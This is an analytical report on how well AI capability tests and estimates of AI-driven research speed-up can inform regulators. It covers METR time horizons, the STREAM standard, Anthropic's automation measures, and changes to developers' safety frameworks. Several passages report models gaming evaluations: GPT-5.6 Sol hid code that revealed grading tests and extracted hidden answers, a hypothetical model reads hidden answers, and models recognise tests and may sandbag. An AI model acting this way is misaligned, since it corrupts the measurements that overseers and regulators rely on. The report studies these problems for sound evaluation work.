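Other criticisms concern the construct validity of time horizons (whether they measure what they are meant to measure) rather than their precision. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human testers are a small, biased sample. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on the trend greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. METR acknowledges much of this. Its tasks are tidier than most paid work, and the same method gives time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

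### One model and three time horizons

METR's June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single scoring decision can matter. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, its submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

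METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Each choice rests on an assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may understate its ability, while counting it as success assumes it could have. Discarding the attempts would be fair if the model cheated at random, but a model might well cheat more on tasks it finds hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks most useful for estimating a high time horizon.

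METR got a result of 71 hours by changing one rule in the same test, though a reader who saw only the interval of 5 to 40 hours would reasonably conclude that 71 was very unlikely. A confidence interval shows only how much the result might vary if testers drew new tasks and followed the same rules. When the choice of rule matters this much, the developer should report the result under each reasonable alternative, as METR did.

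METR has since changed the test. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also says in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Longer tasks should help METR find the limits of strong models. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but people have to judge the answers, and their disagreements are another source of error.

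### What the interval leaves out

Weak elicitation, a failure to draw out everything a model can do, makes a model look less capable than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which tools, better supporting software and step-by-step prompting each raised models' scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. A genuine success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may not have drawn it out.

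Some models also recognise when they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a model recognises 80% of staged trials and behaves perfectly in those, but takes an unauthorised action in 5% of the others. In 1,000 trials it will take about ten such actions, giving a measured rate of 1% with an interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. If the model never mistakes real work for a test, its rate in use will be 5%. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could also deliberately do badly on it, making its abilities look less dangerous than they are.

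Flawed test items can lower a score, as when an automatic check rejects correct answers, or raise it, as when a model can pass a task by a trick. For its January suite, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to exploit. Even a few bad tasks matter when a developer wants to claim very high reliability. If 2% of tasks are impossible because of errors, no model can score above 98%, and every model will appear to have a 99% time horizon of zero.

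A test is saturated when the best models have nearly mastered it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called its new suite nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's error intervals widen as a test saturates, but the interval around an ordinary percentage score narrows. A model that answers 196 of 200 questions correctly scores 98% plus or minus 2 points. That result looks precise, but a much stronger model could score at most 2 points higher. The developer should report such a score as a lower limit on the model's ability.

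### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to areas such as cybersecurity. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and wrote 28 criteria. A report gets one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise.

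They wrote it because system cards often leave out basic facts about a test. For example, OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a modified version of a public laboratory test, with open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. The change may have made the test more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the score unless the developer documents such changes well. The criteria that bear most directly on uncertainty are these:

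| For half a point, the report states | For a full point, it also states |
|---|---|
| The number of test items | How testers chose them, if they used only part of a longer test |
| Who wrote the answers or the marking scheme | Whether anyone checked them, and how |
| Whether human graders largely agreed | A statistic that measures their agreement |
| Which version of the model testers used, and with what safeguards | An estimate of how its capability differs from the released version's |
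| The prompts, tools and other elicitation methods | These in detail, with limits on time or text |
| A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Results under other important conditions, or that there were none | Summary statistics for each, or why there were none |
| How well people did on the test | The uncertainty of their score, and any differences between their test and the model's |
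| What evidence would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer recorded this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider |

A report must also say whether notable uncertainties or disagreements arose in interpreting the results. This is the natural place for doubts that nobody can quantify. If a detail would help someone build a weapon, the developer can leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

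The criterion on intervals has a gap, as one of STREAM's examples shows. An imaginary model scores 47.3% on average over ten runs of a 48-question test, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, or 5.2 points either side. Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which alone would give a margin of 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or 5.1 points. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between runs. If the questions varied in difficulty as in Miller's example, including the error from choosing only 48 of them would widen the interval to about 38% to 57%. The narrower interval is correct for a reader who cares only about those 48 questions, but a regulator wants to know how the model does on biology in general. A reporting rule should make developers state which sources of error an interval covers.

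STREAM also asks developers to say what score would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose that score before the test. In another of its examples, a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A model that scored 57%, plus or minus 7 points, would pass if the developer looked only at the score. A more cautious developer would use the upper end of the interval, 64%, and keep testing.

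The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test well, as long as outsiders could see from the report that the test was bad. This is a modest aim, but regulators would still learn much more from such reports than from what SB 53 requires.

### Stating and justifying assumptions

A safety conclusion needs more than a well-reported score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions that connect their tests to their claims about safety, and justify each one. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. To claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer would have to defend three assumptions:

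- The testers considered every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at the dangerous task they stand for.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability.

The second assumption is harder to meet than it seems. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can explain a difficult laboratory technique, and the model fails. This is reassuring only if a weapon maker would need that technique, because the model may still be dangerous if there is an easier route that avoids it.

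Claims about future models need further assumptions. Developers often rely on warning signs, meaning weaker capabilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the weaker capabilities must come first and developers test often enough to catch them in time. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify these assumptions rigorously.

They are more optimistic about testing for misuse by people. Testers can compare a model with what human attackers know and can do, and can give themselves better access to it than an attacker would have. Harm from a model acting on its own is harder to assess, because the model might find methods that no person has considered or deliberately do badly on the test.

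Independent experts would review the justifications. If these were inadequate, regulation could require the developer to stop development. Since Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot yet justify several of the assumptions, a strict version of the rule could halt much of the work on frontier models. A legislature could instead require only the list and the expert review. Officials would then see which parts of a safety claim rest on evidence and which rest on judgement, and could decide case by case how to handle the weak parts.

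### A sample disclosure

A developer can report most of this in a few paragraphs. The following example describes an imaginary model that took the test of 200 software faults from 40 programs.

> The model repaired 120 of 200 software faults, or 60%, with one attempt at each. The 95% confidence interval, 48% to 72%, accounts for the choice of faults, variation in the model's answers, and similarities between faults in the same program. Testers turned off the model's safeguards and gave it the program's code, a command line and up to two hours for each fault. An automatic check judged the repairs. In ten other cases, the model passed the check by reading the hidden answers, and the score counts these as failures. Counting them as successes would give 65%, and leaving them out would give 63%. Solutions to eight of the faults were on the web before the model was trained, and it repaired all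 eight. Without them, the score is 58%. Reviewers examined a random 20 of the 70 other failures and found two correct repairs that the check had wrongly rejected, which suggests that the score is three or four points too low. A second run with twice the time limit scored 64%, although some of that gain may be luck. The score probably understates how many such faults the model can repair. The test did not measure whether the model can find faults by itself. Before the test, the company decided that a true rate below 75% would be acceptable without extra safeguards. The whole interval is below 75%, but the known errors could raise its upper end above 75%, so the company will add the safeguards.

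## How far companies can measure AI's effect on their own research

A test of software faults has right answers to check a model against. There is no such check for the speed-up that AI brings to AI research, which is a ratio:

speed-up = pace of research with AI ÷ pace the same company would have had without AI

Nobody observes how fast a company's research would have gone without AI, so every method needs a substitute for that pace. Surveys rely on what staff imagine it would have been, trials use people working without AI, and counts of code use an economic model. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic used the company's own past.

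These methods also measure two different things. Researcher uplift covers only the output of the people who do the research. The speed-up of the whole company is usually smaller, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers still have to wait for it. Thomas Kwa of METR uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

company speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

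If computing power stays the same, doubling researchers' output makes the company's research about 1.5 times as fast. To double the pace of research, researchers would have to produce about 3.5 times as much. The exponents behind these estimates are guesses, but a company can report a large increase in its researchers' output and a much smaller increase in its overall pace without contradicting itself.

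### What staff report

Surveys are easy to run and give the largest estimates. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users, according to a post by Hjalmar Wijk in *wunan's Shortform*. Wijk suspected that the figures were inflated. A mean that far above the median comes from a few very high answers. If five people answer 1.5x, 1.5x, 2x, 2x and 10x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.4x.

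By March 2026, the median uplift in Anthropic's survey was 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October, users of the company's most capable internal model put their uplift at about 12 on average. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 4 would speed up the company by a factor of 2.1, and an uplift of 12 by a factor of 3.9. But Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview said that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling the company's pace, so Anthropic evidently did not take its survey at face value. One likely reason for the gap is that people answer for the tasks where AI helps most. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the day's work still takes 54% as long, which is an uplift of 1.8.

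Anthropic also used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR published a review of that argument and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

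In a survey of 20 people, one answer moves the result by five percentage points. Even if all 20 said that a model could not replace a junior researcher, as many as 14% of similar staff could disagree (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, but still raises the more basic objection that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automates all of it. A survey about whether a model can replace people would miss that speedup.

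Better survey questions help only up to a point. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Respondents can honestly give both answers, because they may use AI for some work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, survey answers depend partly on what respondents have read.

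### Trials with and without AI

That finding came from a 2025 randomised trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Because the assignment was random, the tasks done with AI should have been about as hard as the others, so the difference in how long they took is an estimate of AI's effect.

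The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. AI had increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. At these averages, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed it took 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

The trial is good evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. It doesn't show how wrong Anthropic's researchers are now, because the programmers in the trial had only moderate experience with AI and used the tools of early 2025, while Anthropic's staff use much better models all day. The trial therefore doesn't justify dividing every survey answer by 1.5, which would turn a reported uplift of 2 into 1.3.

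METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group. METR considers the data unreliable because the people and tasks most helped by AI had dropped out.

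Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks from the study. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. A programmer might have ten tasks, nine of which take four hours each with or without AI, while the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 38 with it, a saving of 32%. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

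The remaining tasks had other problems. Some programmers failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Those who worked on something else while an AI agent ran had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks its result is probably a lower limit on the true benefit, and expects the selection problem to get worse as the tools improve.

Different study designs would fix some of these problems. METR could give everyone the same tasks so that nobody could hold any back, but the tasks would be less like the programmers' own work. It could assign each person to use AI for all tasks or none, which would make people less selective about their tasks but would also make recruitment harder and the result less precise. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade more people to take part.

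A frontier developer could even require some of its teams to work without AI for a few weeks. It would learn how quickly those teams finished their tasks, but it would still need something like Greenblatt's formula to estimate AI's effect on the company.

### Eight times as much code

Counting output avoids both the opinions and the need for a control group. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. (To merge code is to add it to the company's shared code.) Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, so Kwa used standard economic models to work out what the increase implies. The simplest is

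research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI does nothing for the other work, an eightfold rise in code multiplies research output by 8^β. With β at one half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

This model makes a particular assumption about how far extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments. Economists call the strength of that substitution σ, and the simple model sets it to 1. Kwa tried other values:

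| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because researchers choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they write it quickly and return to their other work, so AI must have sped up their coding a great deal for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day writing it, and a smaller gain in speed is enough to produce the same increase.

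Kwa points out that the result is partly a coincidence. σ has almost no effect on the estimate when output rises about 7.4-fold (*e*²), which is close to the eightfold rise in merged code. If merged code had risen thirtyfold, the three values of σ would give uplifts of 3.5, 5.5 and 8.5. The method could therefore become much less precise if the amount of merged code keeps growing.

The estimate depends heavily on β. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the middle of the range that people he asked thought reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%. A company could measure how its researchers spend their time now, but would have to reconstruct how they spent it before AI.

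The more serious doubts concern the code. AI may take more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, the ten programmers with data from tasks both with and without AI allowed added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 leaves 4.4. Kwa also tried a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which gave an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. With both adjustments, the uplift is 1.8 to 2.1.

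Researchers may also write code because it's fun, or code that is barely worth having, such as a web page to display a project's task list. Kwa considers all this plausible but thinks the effects would have to be very large to bring the uplift below 2, and he estimates it at about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Only Anthropic's model Claude checked his mathematics.

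If Kwa's simple estimate of 2.8 is right, the company would be about 1.8 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not doubled its pace. A wide range of conclusions is defensible even though the count of code is exact. Anthropic could narrow that range by having people judge the length and usefulness of a random sample of code merged before and after it began using AI.

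### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover research as a whole, not just code. Its main figure is the share of research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision, a level of automation Anthropic labels AL4. That share rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August. In its September post on the index, Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

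A model may overstate its own contribution, but the February figure limits how often the raters could have wrongly credited Claude with work that people led. If they had done so for 5% of that work, the February share would have been at least about 5%. So most of the 26% is probably not a labelling error, provided the raters were equally strict in both months. Anthropic could test this by having the August raters re-rate the February work, and by asking people to rate a random sample without seeing the models' ratings.

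Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work and did it instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The index leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, which could matter more.

Anthropic's data is also a short series to forecast from. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of it, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the forecast depends heavily on the curve chosen. If Claude's share gains another 25 points every six months, it will be 51% in February 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the earlier values of 1% and 26%, it will be about 92% by then.

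### METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough attempt to measure how much AI speeds up a company's research. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, headcount, amount of code and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 staff interviews. Two Anthropic specialists worked closely with them. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information as too sensitive.

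METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number for each model. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is that the pace has roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate is less precise, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

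This estimate depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

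The result also depends on where the faster period begins. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, as described in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) if the break came at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 (from 15.7 to 67.4) if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6. So few models follow the later break that one strong result can determine the slope. In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). METR had several more months of data than Todd did, as well as the unreleased models.

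The earlier period may not be a fair baseline either. METR says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 could have been unusually slow. If the index now rises by 28.5 points a year, the speed-up is 1.9 times with a baseline of 15 points a year, but only 1.5 times with a baseline of 19. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have risen two to three times as fast as scores for other models. These models arrived partway through METR's baseline period, so some of the later speed may come from a better training method that people invented.

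The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, including the chance that automating more research tasks will speed up progress further.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI may not be responsible for all of the increase. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain about this estimate, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and rarely contributes on its own.

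METR cannot compare Anthropic with an identical company that has no AI, so the 80% is a judgement about internal evidence. If the share applies to the extra pace, then

speed-up from AI = 1 + share due to AI × (total speed-up − 1)

| Total speed-up | If AI caused half of the extra pace | If AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

METR's central figures imply that AI has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, close to the 1.8 from Kwa's simple model. The agreement is encouraging but only weak support, because both figures rest on guesses. Both are far below the uplift of 12 that staff reported in October. METR considered the staff reports very weak evidence because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort. The polls also compared current work with work without any AI, whereas METR compares Anthropic with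 a period when its staff already used AI.

### The redactions and the reaction

The public version of METR's report to Anthropic leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should.

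In a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the danger METR is worried about. This is a reason to keep the evidence from the public but not from a regulator. Zvi, who would have liked fewer redactions, supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

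KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An official who read only the public report would have underestimated the acceleration and could not have discovered the error from the report itself. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to models.

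Most forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Zvi was not surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy.

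### Anthropic's threshold and its share offering

The threshold is reached when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic had to decide whether it had reached this point while preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on 26 October and the first amendment on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that the original prospectus warned investors that AI-accelerated research might improve models faster than the company could develop safeguards.

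Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares what Anthropic said over the next few days:

| Date | Document | Statement about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | First amendment to the prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met it |

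According to the second amendment, Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner notes that the last two statements can both be true, because the system card is about one model and the amendment is about the company's direction.

The distinction matters to a regulator because an outsider can check a measured rate of progress against test scores but cannot check an expectation about models that do not yet exist. A law that used the same threshold would have to say whether a forecast counts. Including forecasts gives officials more warning, but two companies with identical results could then report different answers because one is more optimistic. Anthropic's audience also includes investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan,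 so some investors may see reaching the threshold as good news.

### What a regulator could use

Some of these figures are good enough for particular decisions, as long as the regulator also gets the information needed to interpret them.

| Figure | Possible use | Information needed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Noticing a sudden change in how people work | The exact questions, how many people were asked, and all the answers, including blanks |
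| Randomised trial | Checking whether staff overestimate AI's help | How many people and tasks dropped out |
| Merged code per person | Following changes from one quarter to the next | Outside checks on a sample of the code, and the time spent coding |
| Share of research that AI leads | Deciding where to inspect human oversight | Human ratings of a random sample, and old work rated again by the new method |
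| Rate of improvement in test scores | Judging whether progress has sped up | Scores for unreleased models, and results with other baselines |
| Company's statement that it has met a threshold | Opening an inquiry | The measurements and forecasts behind the statement |

None of these measures can reliably show whether AI has doubled a company's pace. Suppose an official assumes that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 has an 80% chance of containing the true total speed-up, with errors equally likely in either direction on a ratio scale. There is then about a 50% chance that Anthropic's pace has at least doubled, and a lower chance that AI alone has doubled it. But there is about an 80% chance that the pace has risen by at least half, which could be enough for an official deciding whether to send inspectors.

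## Whether figures from different developers can be compared

An official who concludes that Anthropic's research has sped up by half can't tell from the published figures whether its competitors' research has too. On Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August 2026. In the middle of that month, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). Agents therefore supplied about 76% of its workdays (3.1 ÷ 4.1). But OpenAI counted how much work agents do, while Anthropic judged who leads it, so the figures don't show that OpenAI had automated three times as much of its research as Anthropic. If people had led everything that OpenAI's agents did, OpenAI could still have reported 3.1, but it would have scored close to zero on Anthropic's index.

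An official might also compare a developer with its own past, or with a threshold in a law. The same bias affects these comparisons differently. Suppose developer A always overstates its results by ten points and developer B by four:

| Comparison | Effect of the bias | What the official needs |
|---|---|---|
| A this year with A last year | None, because the ten points cancel out | The same test, harness and definitions in both years |
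| A with B on one date | A's lead over B is six points too large | The same test, harness and definitions at both companies |
| A with a legal threshold | A's result is ten points too high | A measure that matches the law's definition, and an estimate of its bias |

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which does not favour any provider's own tools, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what information the model retains during a long task.

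If a competitor announced that its model scored 80% using a harness the competitor designed, the model would look much better than Astra at 62.7% and much worse than Astra at 99.9%. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. But an official who wants to know what Astra can do should pay more attention to the 99.9%, because customers and attackers can use a good harness too.

A standard harness gives every model the same tools, but it can still favor models that learned to use similar tools during training. A developer can address this by reporting both the model's score on the standard harness and its best score on any harness, with each clearly labeled.

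### Who wrote the code

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, and that engineers then reviewed and accepted the generated code. The 19 months between the two figures probably explain much of the gap, but the companies may also have counted AI-written code differently.

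Even figures from the same developer may not be comparable. In June 2024, Google researchers reported that AI completion tools supplied 50% of code characters. They divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand, excluding pasted text. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure for all new code that was roughly half as large. Google's engineers almost certainly had not halved their use of AI in that time, so the two figures must measure different things.

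Suppose engineers type 25 of every 100 characters a company merges, accept 25 from a completion tool and paste 10 from elsewhere, while AI agents write the other 40. Google's 2024 formula includes only typed and accepted characters, so AI's share is 25 out of 50, or 50%. If the company counts everything AI wrote, the share is 65%, and if it counts only the agents' work, 40%. A reporting rule could avoid this inconsistency by having companies report all four components, from which readers could calculate whichever share they wanted.

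### Seven systems with both measures

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that figures from different companies and years fit together. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind this assumption. The audit covers 62 systems and evidence published up to 12 August 2026. Costa recorded each system's training compute, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and its time horizon from METR, and logged revisions and corrections to the tests as separate dated events. The two measures hardly overlap:

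| Public data | Closed systems (27) | Systems with downloadable weights (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8 | 35 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

An analyst studying how much capability a given amount of training compute produces has only seven systems to work with. None of them is from 2026, because the audit found no compute figure for any closed system released this year. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, since they depend on which companies disclose and when. Requiring developers to publish training compute would fill many of the gaps with little extra work, because developers already have to estimate the figure to know which laws apply to them.

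The evidence on capability also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 come from METR's time horizons. These are valuable, but they share tasks and methods, so a mistake at METR could affect all 52.

Comparisons over time have a further problem when the test changes. Seven systems in the audit had time horizons from both METR's old task suite and its new one. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the two sets and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplied every time horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.21, a system whose time horizon was four times another's on the old suite would have one about 5.3 times as long on the new suite. An analyst who joined old results to new ones could mistake some of this effect for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to measure the slope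 well, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a 10% departure from a slope of 1.

Costa chose the 62 systems, so the percentages describe that sample, not the whole industry. Developers have private data that might fill many of the gaps for their own forecasts, but not for anyone else's.

### Thresholds that change

Under SB 53 and the EU Code, the most important thresholds are often those a developer sets in its own safety framework. So a developer can pass either because its model is safer than expected or because it moved the threshold, and officials need to be able to tell which.

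In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how easily readers can spot such changes. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, or if it changed who had to act or what the developer would disclose. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn of the change.

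Developers had published an account of the changes for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 of them (36%). For another 134 (34%), they named the general kind of commitment but didn't say what had changed or in which direction. They didn't mention the remaining 118 (30%). The rate of undisclosed change among these eight pairs is therefore 30% or 64%, depending on whether a vague mention counts as disclosure. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of those revisions.

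Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The accounts did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide these changes, since the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have added.

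One change removed a number that an official could have checked. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from 2020–2024 rates. The new version drops the 2x and compares progress with "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Suppose an index of progress rose by 10 points a year in 2020–2024, 18 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The 2026 rate is 2.2 times the 2020–2024 rate, which clearly meets the old threshold, but only about 1.2 times the 2025 rate. Under the new wording, a developer could argue either that the threshold had been met or that it had not.

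The direction of the changes is better established than the disclosure rate. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The models' coding largely matched Zhu's on what had changed and whether it was weaker, but matched less closely on how clearly a developer had announced it.

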